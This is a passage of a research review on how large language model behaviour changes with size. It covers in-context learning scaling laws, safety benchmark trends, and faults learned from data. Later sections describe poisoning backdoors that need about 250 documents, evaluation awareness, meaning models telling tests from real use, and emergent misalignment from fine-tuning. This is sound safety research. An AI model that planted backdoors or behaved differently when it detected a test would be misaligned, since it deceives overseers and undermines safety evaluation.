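A researcher who has tested an 8B model with 1 to 16 demonstrations might want to predict how the same model would do with 500 demonstrations, or how a 1T model would do. A formula fitted to the 8B model's results can make the first prediction well and still be useless for the second, because its constants describe only the 8B model.

The reinforcement-learning study by Tan and colleagues shows the same contrast for training steps instead of demonstrations. Curves fitted to the first 30% of each model's training closely matched the rest, but the curve for the 72B model needed two constants from that model.

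### A Bayesian law for demonstrations

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the first kind of forecast. They treat the model as if it used Bayes' theorem to work out which task the prompt contains:

1. Before any demonstrations, the model gives each possible task m a prior probability ρ_m. These probabilities add up to 1.
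2. Under task m, a demonstration like those in the prompt has probability P_m. If all demonstrations are independent and equally informative, n of them have probability P_m^n.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of task m after n demonstrations is ρ_m P_m^n divided by the sum of this product over all tasks.
4. The probability of the next correct answer is the average of P_m over the tasks, weighted by the probabilities from step 3:

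p(n) = Σ ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m P_m^n.

Real demonstrations contain many tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by an efficiency coefficient K, which they estimate from the data. With one right task (+) and a single alternative (−), the law becomes

p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)].

Each demonstration multiplies the odds of the right task by (P₊/P₋)^K. As an invented example, let P₊ be 0.9, P₋ 0.3, ρ₊ 0.1 and K 1. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each demonstration triples them. After two demonstrations they are even, so the model gives the correct answer a probability halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, or 60%. After four they are 9 to 1, and the probability is 84%. The probability can never exceed 90%. If K were 0.25, the model would need eight demonstrations to reach 60%.

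The main alternative is a power law for the loss on the answer, the negative logarithm of its probability:

loss = Cn^(−a) + F.

F is the floor that the loss approaches. Arora and colleagues also call it K, but it is unrelated to the efficiency coefficient K. The table continues the invented example. The first curve is the one just described. The second also follows the Bayesian law, but with P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.313, ρ₊ = 0.096 and K = 1.38. The third is a power law with a floor of zero, drawn through the values for one and two demonstrations.

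| Demonstrations | Bayesian, ceiling 90% | Bayesian, ceiling 80% | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | undefined |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 81% |
| 64 | 90% | 80% | 95% |

The power law rises more slowly than the two Bayesian curves at first, but later passes both of their ceilings. The Bayesian curves are identical up to two demonstrations but end ten points apart, so even with the right formula, a researcher has to measure far enough to see the curve begin to level off before forecasting the gains.

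### Tests on toy models and real ones

Arora and colleagues first trained seven small networks, from 8M to 114M parameters, on artificial sequences from five random processes. A prompt contained example sequences from one process, and the network had to predict the last symbol of each. The two smallest networks didn't learn from the examples, so the averages cover the other five networks.

For the main test, they fitted each law to the first 5% of a network's curve and predicted the remaining 95%. The typical error, as a fraction of the average true probability, was 0.0493 for the Bayesian law, 0.0621 for the power law, and 0.0814 and 0.1138 for two S-shaped alternatives.

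The advantage depends on having very little data. With the first 10% of each curve, the average errors were 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law, and with 20% the two were almost equal. A more flexible version of the Bayesian law, with 31 constants instead of 16, fitted the complete curves slightly better than the simple version but had an extrapolation error of 0.182, the worst of all.

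The next experiments used seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, from 1B to 405B parameters. Six datasets covered factual statements, logic questions, personality questions and harmful requests. Each prompt contained as many demonstrations as would fit in 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens. The average error was 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for the other S-shaped curve and 0.168 for the power law. Most differences between laws were not statistically significant. Harmful requests contributed the most to these averages, making up about two thirds of the Bayesian law's error on the 405B model.

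These tests on real models did not extrapolate to more examples or to larger models. Arora and colleagues fitted every law to the full curve of each model, so the errors measure how well a formula describes the data used to fit it. They also fitted each model separately, so the constants for Llama 3.1 405B came from its own answers, not from predictions based on smaller models.

A real test across sizes would fit the curves of the 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models, plot each constant against size, and extend the trends about fiftyfold before looking at the 405B curve. The constants may vary too much for this to work. On the logic questions, K was 0.03 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 1.54 for the instruction-tuned version, a 46-fold difference at the same size. But the base model's estimated ceiling on this four-option test was 23%, about what guessing would give. Demonstrations hardly improved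 its answers, so there was little data for estimating how efficiently it used them.

The Bayesian law also can't describe a score that rises and then falls. As n grows, the average in step 4 shifts towards tasks with a higher P, so p(n) never decreases. Arora and colleagues found that many models got worse near the end of their context window, and left out the last tenth of it. Some declines start much earlier. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested several models with 4 to 128 demonstrations. On MNLI, a test of judging how two sentences are logically related, Qwen2.5-7B was well ahead of the other models with 4 demonstrations and behind all of them with 128. On open-ended tasks, models tended to keep improving over the whole range.

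### Adding training computation to the formula

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, put both kinds of forecast into one formula. For a model trained with C arithmetic operations and given a prompt of n tokens, the predicted score is

[1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × σ(L − n).

The first factor rises with training computation and the second with prompt length, and both level off at 1. L is the longest prompt the model can handle. The function σ is close to 1 for prompts shorter than L and close to 0 for longer ones. The paper prints n − L, which would reverse this under the usual definition of σ. The researchers estimate A, C₀, α, B, n₀ and β separately for each type of task.

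The formula was fitted to 12 versions of just two models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, with prompt limits from about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens. Prompts contained up to 511 examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common-sense questions and 0.007 for translation into English.

To test the formula on longer prompts, Montgomery and colleagues refitted it without any prompts above 10,000 tokens and predicted the scores for those prompts. The errors were 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense questions and 0.006 for translation. These forecasts are good, but they may have been easy to make because scores levelled off quickly as demonstrations were added. A comparison with the simplest forecast, that scores stay the same after 10,000 tokens, would have shown how much the formula contributes.

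They also tested the original formula on five models they had not used to fit it, two of them larger than 13B. The table shows the actual score minus the predicted score.

| Held-out model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.057 | +0.008 | −0.057 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.066 | +0.260 | +0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.069 | +0.051 | +0.017 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.054 |
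| Llama 2 70B | −0.002 | −0.031 | −0.025 |

Unlike the Bayesian study, this one predicted the performance of larger models from smaller ones. Llama 2 70B is more than five times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the prediction errors for it are small. But the researchers tested each held-out model at only one prompt length, its context limit. That checks the curve at a single point and doesn't show how much the 70B model gained as demonstrations were added. Montgomery and colleagues warn that the formula may fail for models trained with far more computation, since the two models in the fit differ only twofold in training computation.

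Because the formula multiplies the two factors, the same demonstrations raise every model's predicted score by the same proportion, so models with a larger first factor gain more points. With the constants for arithmetic, the first factor is about 0.13 for Llama 2 7B and 0.23 for Llama 2 70B. If demonstrations raise the second factor from 0.5 to 1, both scores double, but the 7B model gains about 7 points and the 70B model about 12. The formula can't represent a strong model that does well without demonstrations and gains little from them.

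The formula also does not separate model size from the amount of training data. Llama 3.1 8B is small, but training it on about 15T tokens took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, close to the 8.2 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B. The formula therefore predicts almost the same arithmetic ceiling for both, 22% and 23%.

### Who gains more from demonstrations

In the original GPT-3 tests of few-shot prompting, the benefit of examples often grew with model size, according to *Large Language Models* (2026). Later evidence is less consistent. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models of 8B, 14B and 32B pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown mathematical function and asked for the next output. The 14B and 32B models did appreciably better than the 8B model but did not differ significantly from each other. The paper suggests a logarithmic scaling law. Under such a law, going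 from 14B to 32B should improve performance about 1.5 times as much as going from 8B to 14B. The results look more like levelling off, but three sizes are too few to tell.

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about model size. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort the same 200 news articles into four categories. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over the categories, for each number of examples in the prompt.

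| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout (17B active) | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Gemini Flash Lite (closed) | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |

The 8B model was the weakest without demonstrations and gained the most, 34 points. The two closed models gained at most 5 and 4 points, too little to be statistically significant with 200 articles. The 70B model did worse with any number of demonstrations than with none. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that a model with a strong prior for the task has less to gain from demonstrations.

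Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found the reverse in models that take images as well as text. They asked the models how many legs an animal has, what colour it is, what shape a traffic sign is, which way an object faces and where one object is relative to another. In 510 of the 1,160 images, such as one of a peacock with three legs, the right answer conflicts with the model's prior. The next table averages the accuracies they reported over the five tasks for a small and a larger model from each of five families. The gain is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no demonstrations to 16.

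| Family | Small model, 0 shots | Gain | Larger model, 0 shots | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (4B, 38B) | 62.3% | +0.1 | 66.1% | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 32B) | 41.6% | −8.6 | 61.3% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL (4B, 32B) | 66.0% | +3.7 | 69.6% | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (4B, 27B) | 48.5% | −10.3 | 58.2% | +19.5 |
| Gemma 4 (E4B, 31B) | 57.8% | −0.8 | 74.4% | +11.9 |

The larger model gained more in every family, although it started from a higher score. The exact size of the gains is less certain, because a summary table in the same paper lists a gain of 18.3 points for InternVL3.5 38B, which doesn't match the task-by-task results.

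In the two largest Qwen3-VL models, the gains came almost entirely from the images that conflict with the prior. On these images, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy by 15.1 points for the 32B model and 27.2 points for the 235B model, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 3 points. The 4B and 8B models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the conflicting images. The content of the demonstrations also affected the larger models more. On simple drawings, 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers left the 2B model's accuracy unchanged at about 64% but lowered the 235B model's from 81% to 58%. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger language models tend to follow wrong labels more.

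### Ceilings, answer formats and post-training

Part of the conflict comes from how much room a model has to improve. In the Bayesian example above, raising ρ₊ from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts the starting score from 36% to 84%. The largest possible gain falls from 54 points to 6, although the model responds to each demonstration as before. A large model may well start with a high ρ₊ for sorting news by topic and a low one for counting the legs of an altered peacock. It would then gain little in the first study and a lot in the second.

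One correction is to divide the gain by the initial error, as Wang and colleagues do for the colour questions. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on images that conflict with its prior, which removed 89% of its errors on them. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.7% to 87.9%, so the difference between the two kinds of image isn't just a ceiling effect. If we count the gap between F1 and a perfect score as the error in the news study, the best number of demonstrations removed 72% of it for Llama 3.1 8B, 34% for GPT-4o-mini and 32% for Gemini. The 8B model still gained the most, but by this measure its gain is a little over twice Gemini's, rather than about nine times.

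Much of the 8B model's gain probably came from learning the answer format. A single demonstration raised its F1 by 34 points. One labeled article can't teach a model to distinguish four categories, but it can show that the reply should be a category name. Wang and colleagues' larger models may have benefited in the same way, because a reply counted as correct only if the exact answer appeared in curly brackets. On the direction questions, Qwen3.5 27B scored 28.3% without demonstrations and 72.8% with 16, while the 4B model from the same family scored 64.2% without any. On plain drawings, the 27B model went from 15.0%, slightly below chance, to 99.9%. It could evidently detect which way the objects faced, so the demonstrations must have clarified the question or the form of the answer.

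Formatting also makes the 70B model's losses in the news study hard to interpret. With five demonstrations, its F1 was 25.6% when Dwivedi and Soni read the replies with their first program and 78.5% with a corrected one. They attribute the low score to long replies that put the category at the end. But their settings cut off replies after 20 tokens, before the category appears in the example they quote, and the first program, as printed, searches the whole reply, so it would have found a category at the end. The corrected program takes the first category word it finds, so it would label a reply that opens by mentioning "a business dispute" as Business even if the model then chose World. Some of the remaining losses could therefore come from the scoring.

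The choice of demonstrations may also have contributed. With one, two or three demonstrations, the prompt leaves out at least one of the four categories, and the 70B model did worst at these numbers. The 8B model's collapse at eight demonstrations is also puzzling. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the prompt overwhelmed the model's context capacity, but eight short news items take up a tiny part of its context window, and in Krishna Kumar's tests the same model did well on film reviews with eight demonstrations.

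Post-training can change the gain independently of size. The two dense Llama models in the news study come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so they may differ in post-training as well as in size. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a model with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations. Its accuracy rose by more than 15% between 8 and 512 demonstrations, compared with about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini. All three models had already seen the answer format in the first eight demonstrations, which makes the extra training a more likely cause of the difference.

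Qwen3.5 4B improved on the vision tasks with 4 demonstrations but got worse with 16. Wang and colleagues suggest that prompt length may be the cause, since 16 or 32 demonstrations with images can take more than 100,000 tokens. A small model that handles long prompts badly will seem to learn little from 16 demonstrations, even if it learns from 4.

A cleaner comparison would use base models of several sizes from one family and score the probability of each possible answer, so the wording of replies doesn't matter. Every prompt would include all the categories. The researcher could then predict the largest model's gain from the smaller models before measuring it. None of these studies took all of these steps.

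## Which behavioural and safety findings persist across a wide range of sizes

Some safety measures and some faults learned from training data hardly changed across the model sizes researchers have compared, while planning ability rose with size. Two other reported trends looked different when researchers tested more models or used other training data.

### Planning ability rose much faster than caution

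A model can complete a task safely only if it can complete the task at all, so a single safety score may partly measure competence. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, separated the two by asking 23 models to plan a robot's actions in 1,044 situations. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but lets the child reach it, whereas shutting it in a drawer achieves the goal safely. The researchers did not tell the models which actions were dangerous. A program then checked each plan against formal rules, which gave three measures:

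- Feasibility (F) is the share of plans that achieve the goal.
- Safety (S) is the share that achieve the goal without triggering a danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share that avoid the danger, whether or not the plan works.

Eighteen of the models were open. They had 3B to 671B total parameters and came from several families with different post-training. Feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety intention only from 37.6% to 56.9%. In linear fits against the logarithm of total size, each tenfold increase in size went with a rise of 26.8 points in feasibility, 12.0 in safety and 4.5 in safety intention.

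Across all 23 models, the safety score (S) was close to feasibility (F) multiplied by safety intention (SI). Between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 405B, which come from neighbouring releases, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%, so their product rose from 0.2% to 27.3%. If safety intention had stayed at 41.4%, the product would still have reached 21.7%, so most of the apparent gain in safety comes from the larger model producing more plans that work. By the same estimate, working but dangerous plans also rose, from about 0.3% of tasks to at least 25%.

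Safe completions rise steeply with size among small models, so a researcher who recorded nothing else might conclude that larger models are more careful. Extending that trend would also overestimate safe completions in much larger models, because once nearly every plan works, S can rise only as fast as SI. The closed model Gemini 3 Pro produced working plans for 99.6% of the tasks, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous.

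The full range of feasibility scores overstates the effect of size, because the 99.3% came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with written reasoning turned on. With it off, the same 671B model scored 47.8 points lower. The flat trend in safety intention is also uncertain, because the smallest models' broken plans may avoid a danger only by leaving out a necessary step. If so, the 3B model's 41.4% overstates its awareness of danger, and awareness grows more with size than the fitted line suggests.

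Three closed reasoning models had much higher safety intention than any open one: GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting (81.4%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro (71.6%). Neither reasoning nor closed training alone explains this, since two large open reasoning models scored only 56% to 57%, and two other closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, scored 50.3% and 54.5%. Developers have not published the closed models' sizes, so Zhang and colleagues could not include these models in the fitted lines. For open models, the fitted slope implies a gain of about 9 points in safety intention between 8B and 1T. The closed models' scores suggest that a different training method could add more.

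### Overall safety scores flattened above about 4B

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found a similar levelling off in a much broader set of tests. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and averaged the results over nine areas, including privacy, factual accuracy, secure code, unnecessary refusals and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. To isolate the effect of size, they compared models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, where the developer had used the same post-training for each size.

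In all three families, the overall score rose quickly up to about 4B and slowly after that. Qwen3.5 scored 59.0 at 0.8B, 73.4 at 4B, 74.9 at 9B and 76.3 at 27B, and its 122B mixture-of-experts version (10B active) scored 76.1. If scores are plotted against the logarithm of size, a straight line through the 0.8B and 4B results predicts about 90 at 27B, which is far too high. A line through the 4B and 9B results gives nearly the right score.

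The early rise may partly reflect competence, as in the planning study, because the overall score includes factual accuracy and secure programming. The later plateau is partly because Qwen3.5 9B already scored 98.8 out of 100 on jailbreak resistance, which left larger versions almost no room to improve. Privacy scores had plenty of room but did not improve much with size, at 52.7 for 9B, 48.4 for 27B and 54.1 for 122B.

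Above 4B, post-training made far more difference than size. Deniz and colleagues compared models that other developers had made from the same base by distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. One form of distillation cut a model's score for resisting misleading changes to its input from 56.9 to 2.6. A safety score measured at 8B may therefore be a fair guide to a larger model with the same post-training, but a poor guide to another 8B model with different post-training.

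### Faults learned from shared training data

Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's post-trained version of Llama 3.1, allows an unusually well-controlled comparison of sizes because its 8B, 70B and 405B models use the same fine-tuning data and very similar later training. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3 to study unintended behaviours that models learn from its fine-tuning data. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in a single programming dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formal wording with unrequested code.

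The researchers measured such effects by adding a suspected trigger to ordinary prompts and counting how much more often the behaviour occurred. They compared three learned correlations across the three sizes:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian led to unusually short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" led the model to leave out its usual introductory sentence.
- A backstory about a character in a mathematics question led to a particular format for the solution.

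All three correlations held at every size, with no obvious trend in their strength. The 8B model followed them most consistently, but the 405B model had clearly learned them too.

Because the three models share a base family and fine-tuning data, the result is good evidence that a fifty-fold increase in size doesn't remove this kind of fault. It is weaker evidence about whether the fault shrinks, because Murray and colleagues used the 8B model as their main testbed, and correlations that stand out in one model tend to look weaker in others. Searching mainly in the 8B model could also miss correlations that only the 405B model learns.

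Other experiments also suggest that the data causes these faults. Tülu 3 sometimes denies true statements about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contains about 250 examples that correctly reject false claims of the same form. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accept true claims, the models made the error less often. Later training with preferences and rewards strengthened some correlations in the 8B model and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

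Murray and colleagues also found inappropriate responses in closed models. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They had traced such errors in Tülu 3 to particular training examples, but could not do this for the closed models because they had no access to the training data.

### The number of poisoned documents stayed nearly constant

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting harmful documents into a model's training data. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more poisoned documents for larger models, since these usually train on more text.

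Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training dense models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter and three random seeds for each set-up. The backdoor made a model produce meaningless text after the trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The number needed therefore barely changed with model size, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens at 600M and only 0.00016% at 13B.

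The number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor could stay constant because a larger model may learn from fewer examples, while the additional clean text in its training data may dilute the poison. If so, the number could change beyond 13B parameters. But dilution seems to have little effect on its own. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor required. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size is not public.

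The pre-training result covers a 22-fold range of model sizes, up to 13B parameters, so extending it to 1T means extrapolating to a model 77 times the size of the largest one tested. Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors and did not test whether those from pre-training would survive realistic safety training. They cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models but had not inserted them during pre-training.

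Sensitivity to a fixed number of bad documents is different from sensitivity to a fixed share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted training text worsened small models' predictions of clean text. The relative damage was approximately Cε^a, where ε is the share of corrupted text, and both C and a increased with model size. A higher C means more damage at any given share, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as the share shrinks. Their result therefore doesn't imply that larger models are damaged more at the tiny shares that Souly and colleagues used.

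### Evaluation awareness does not rise in every family

If a model can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use, it might behave better during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that it grows with model size according to a power law. They measured it with linear probes, which look for information in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

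1. They ran contrasting test and deployment prompts through a model and averaged the activations for each kind at every layer.
2. The difference between the two averages gave a direction for each layer.
3. They scored 400 other prompts by how far the activations pointed in that direction.
4. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
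5. They recorded how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5.

The study describes 15 models from 0.27B to 70B in four families: Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. All were instruction-tuned, but by different developers. The paper identifies only ten models in these families, so the total of 15 may include Qwen2.5 models, which Chaudhary and colleagues left out of the main analysis.

The paper plots a smoothed trend line but gives no equation or exponent, so readers can't calculate the power law's prediction for a 1T-parameter model. The power law also can't hold indefinitely, because an AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5. The claim about large models depends heavily on Llama 3.1 70B, the only model above 27B, and Gemma 3 27B departed from its family's pattern.

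Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen2.5 because its probe results were unusual and earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. That work examined mathematics benchmarks, not the prompts in their study. They report in an appendix that awareness in Qwen2.5 did not increase with size as they expected, so excluding it removed a model family that contradicted the law.

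*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) examined the same question with more model sizes per family. Manek used similar probes on prompts from the same benchmark, and also asked each model whether a prompt came from an evaluation or deployment.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
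| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

Awareness fell with size in Gemma 2 on both measures, and in Qwen2.5 it went up and down. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025, so Qwen's drop of 0.10 between 3B and 7B is unlikely to be chance. Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. The models could not complete its questions from the opening words, and its text was less predictable to them than similar comparison text. These results are evidence against simple memorisation, but they can't rule out that the models were trained on text about AI testing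 more generally.

Manek's results confirm that the trend fails in Qwen2.5. They don't directly overturn it in the families that Chaudhary and colleagues included, because the two studies tested different releases of Gemma and Llama. Their agreement on Qwen is enough to reject a universal law, though awareness may still rise with size in some families.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5B to 32B, classify chat transcripts. AUROC rose weakly with size, by about 0.07 per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 8B to 1T would add about 0.15. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 with no change in size. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached 0.714, compared with a human baseline of 0.819.

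Much of this ability came from recognising the format of a test. Nayan and colleagues also tested prompts in which both evaluation and deployment appeared in benchmark and casual formats, so that format alone could not distinguish them. The AUROC of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models rely on format while larger ones often reason about the context, though the largest model it covers, Phi-3 Medium, has only about 14B parameters. If this shift continues at larger sizes, disguising a test's format might prevent an 8B model from recognising the test but not a 1T one.

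None of these four studies tested a model above 70B, and the three later ones stopped at 32B or below. The proposed law therefore remains untested at the sizes it was meant to forecast. A high AUROC also shows only that a model's activations distinguish two kinds of prompt, not that the model behaves differently during a test.

### Emergent misalignment depends on the training data as well as size

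Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about the role of model size.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4B to 671B parameters on 5,400 code examples. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 unfinished sentences. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one, for the five open models with a significant effect in at least one of two training runs.

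| Model | Total size | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3 30B base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B showed a significant effect in both runs. Across all 13 models, the effect correlated with size at r = 0.67, using an outside estimate of 200B for GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that consistent misalignment from insecure code appears only above 200B. Testing only models up to 30B would have revealed little sign of it.

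The apparent threshold depends partly on the test of significance. Averaged over the two runs, the gap was larger in Llama 3.1 70B (1.5) than in Qwen3 235B (1.1), but it varied more. The length of training also matters. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the effect by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A smaller model might therefore show the effect if it were only trained for longer.

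The threshold disappeared when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code. All 12 models they tested became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Some of this increase may not be emergent, because their test includes questions about human safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, reduced this overlap by removing test questions on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible increase. If a model behaved badly in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 40% after, the score is 20/80, or 0.25.

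| Model | Size | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.306 |

The rank correlation between size and this score is −0.12, so these eight models show no useful trend. The two Gemma 3 models scored almost the same, and Qwen3 32B scored slightly lower than Qwen3 8B. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work on medical data in which Qwen3 32B was misaligned in about 42% of cases and Qwen3 8B in at most 9%. So the order of the two Qwen3 models can change with the training data and the test.

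The two 2026 studies are easier to reconcile on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiments after training their models on insecure code, although their broader test found some increase in discrimination. A study of models up to 70B could therefore miss most of the effect if it used insecure code and a short list of questions, but find it easily with other data. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70B, so their results don't contradict the larger effects that Schreiber and Goldstein found at 235B and 671B.

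Both studies are limited as comparisons of size. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset. Ministral 3, which had the highest score, also lost almost 7 points of general ability, which could explain some of its bad answers. The near-zero score of Qwen3.8 27B may come from its design, because the low-rank adapters used for fine-tuning could alter attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use a different mechanism. Applying the same adapters to a small standard transformer and a large hybrid model may therefore change much less of the large one, and researchers could mistake the weaker effect for a benefit of size.

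## Whether internal mechanisms found in smaller models recur in larger ones

Researchers can test a closed model's behaviour through a paid interface, but to study its mechanisms they need its weights and activations, which most such interfaces don't provide. Even with open models, memory limits this work more than behavioural testing, because methods that trace an answer back to parts of the network often need gradients or stored activations from several runs, as well as the weights. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, note that most searches for mechanisms use models of about 8B parameters or fewer.

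The research relies on four main tools and concepts:

- A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.
- A probe, as in the studies of evaluation awareness, reads a particular piece of information from a model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.
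- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Researchers who report that a mechanism recurs in a larger model may mean that the model computes the same function, that the same kind of component computes it, or that the same research method can find it. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a larger model might pick the right name from a sentence, as a smaller one does, but spread the computation over so many attention heads that the method used on the smaller model finds no clear circuit.

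### Attention heads behind in-context learning

The best-known mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. Suppose a text mentions "Zorvan Petrik", and "Zorvan" comes up again later. If each name is one token, the model can complete the pattern in three steps:

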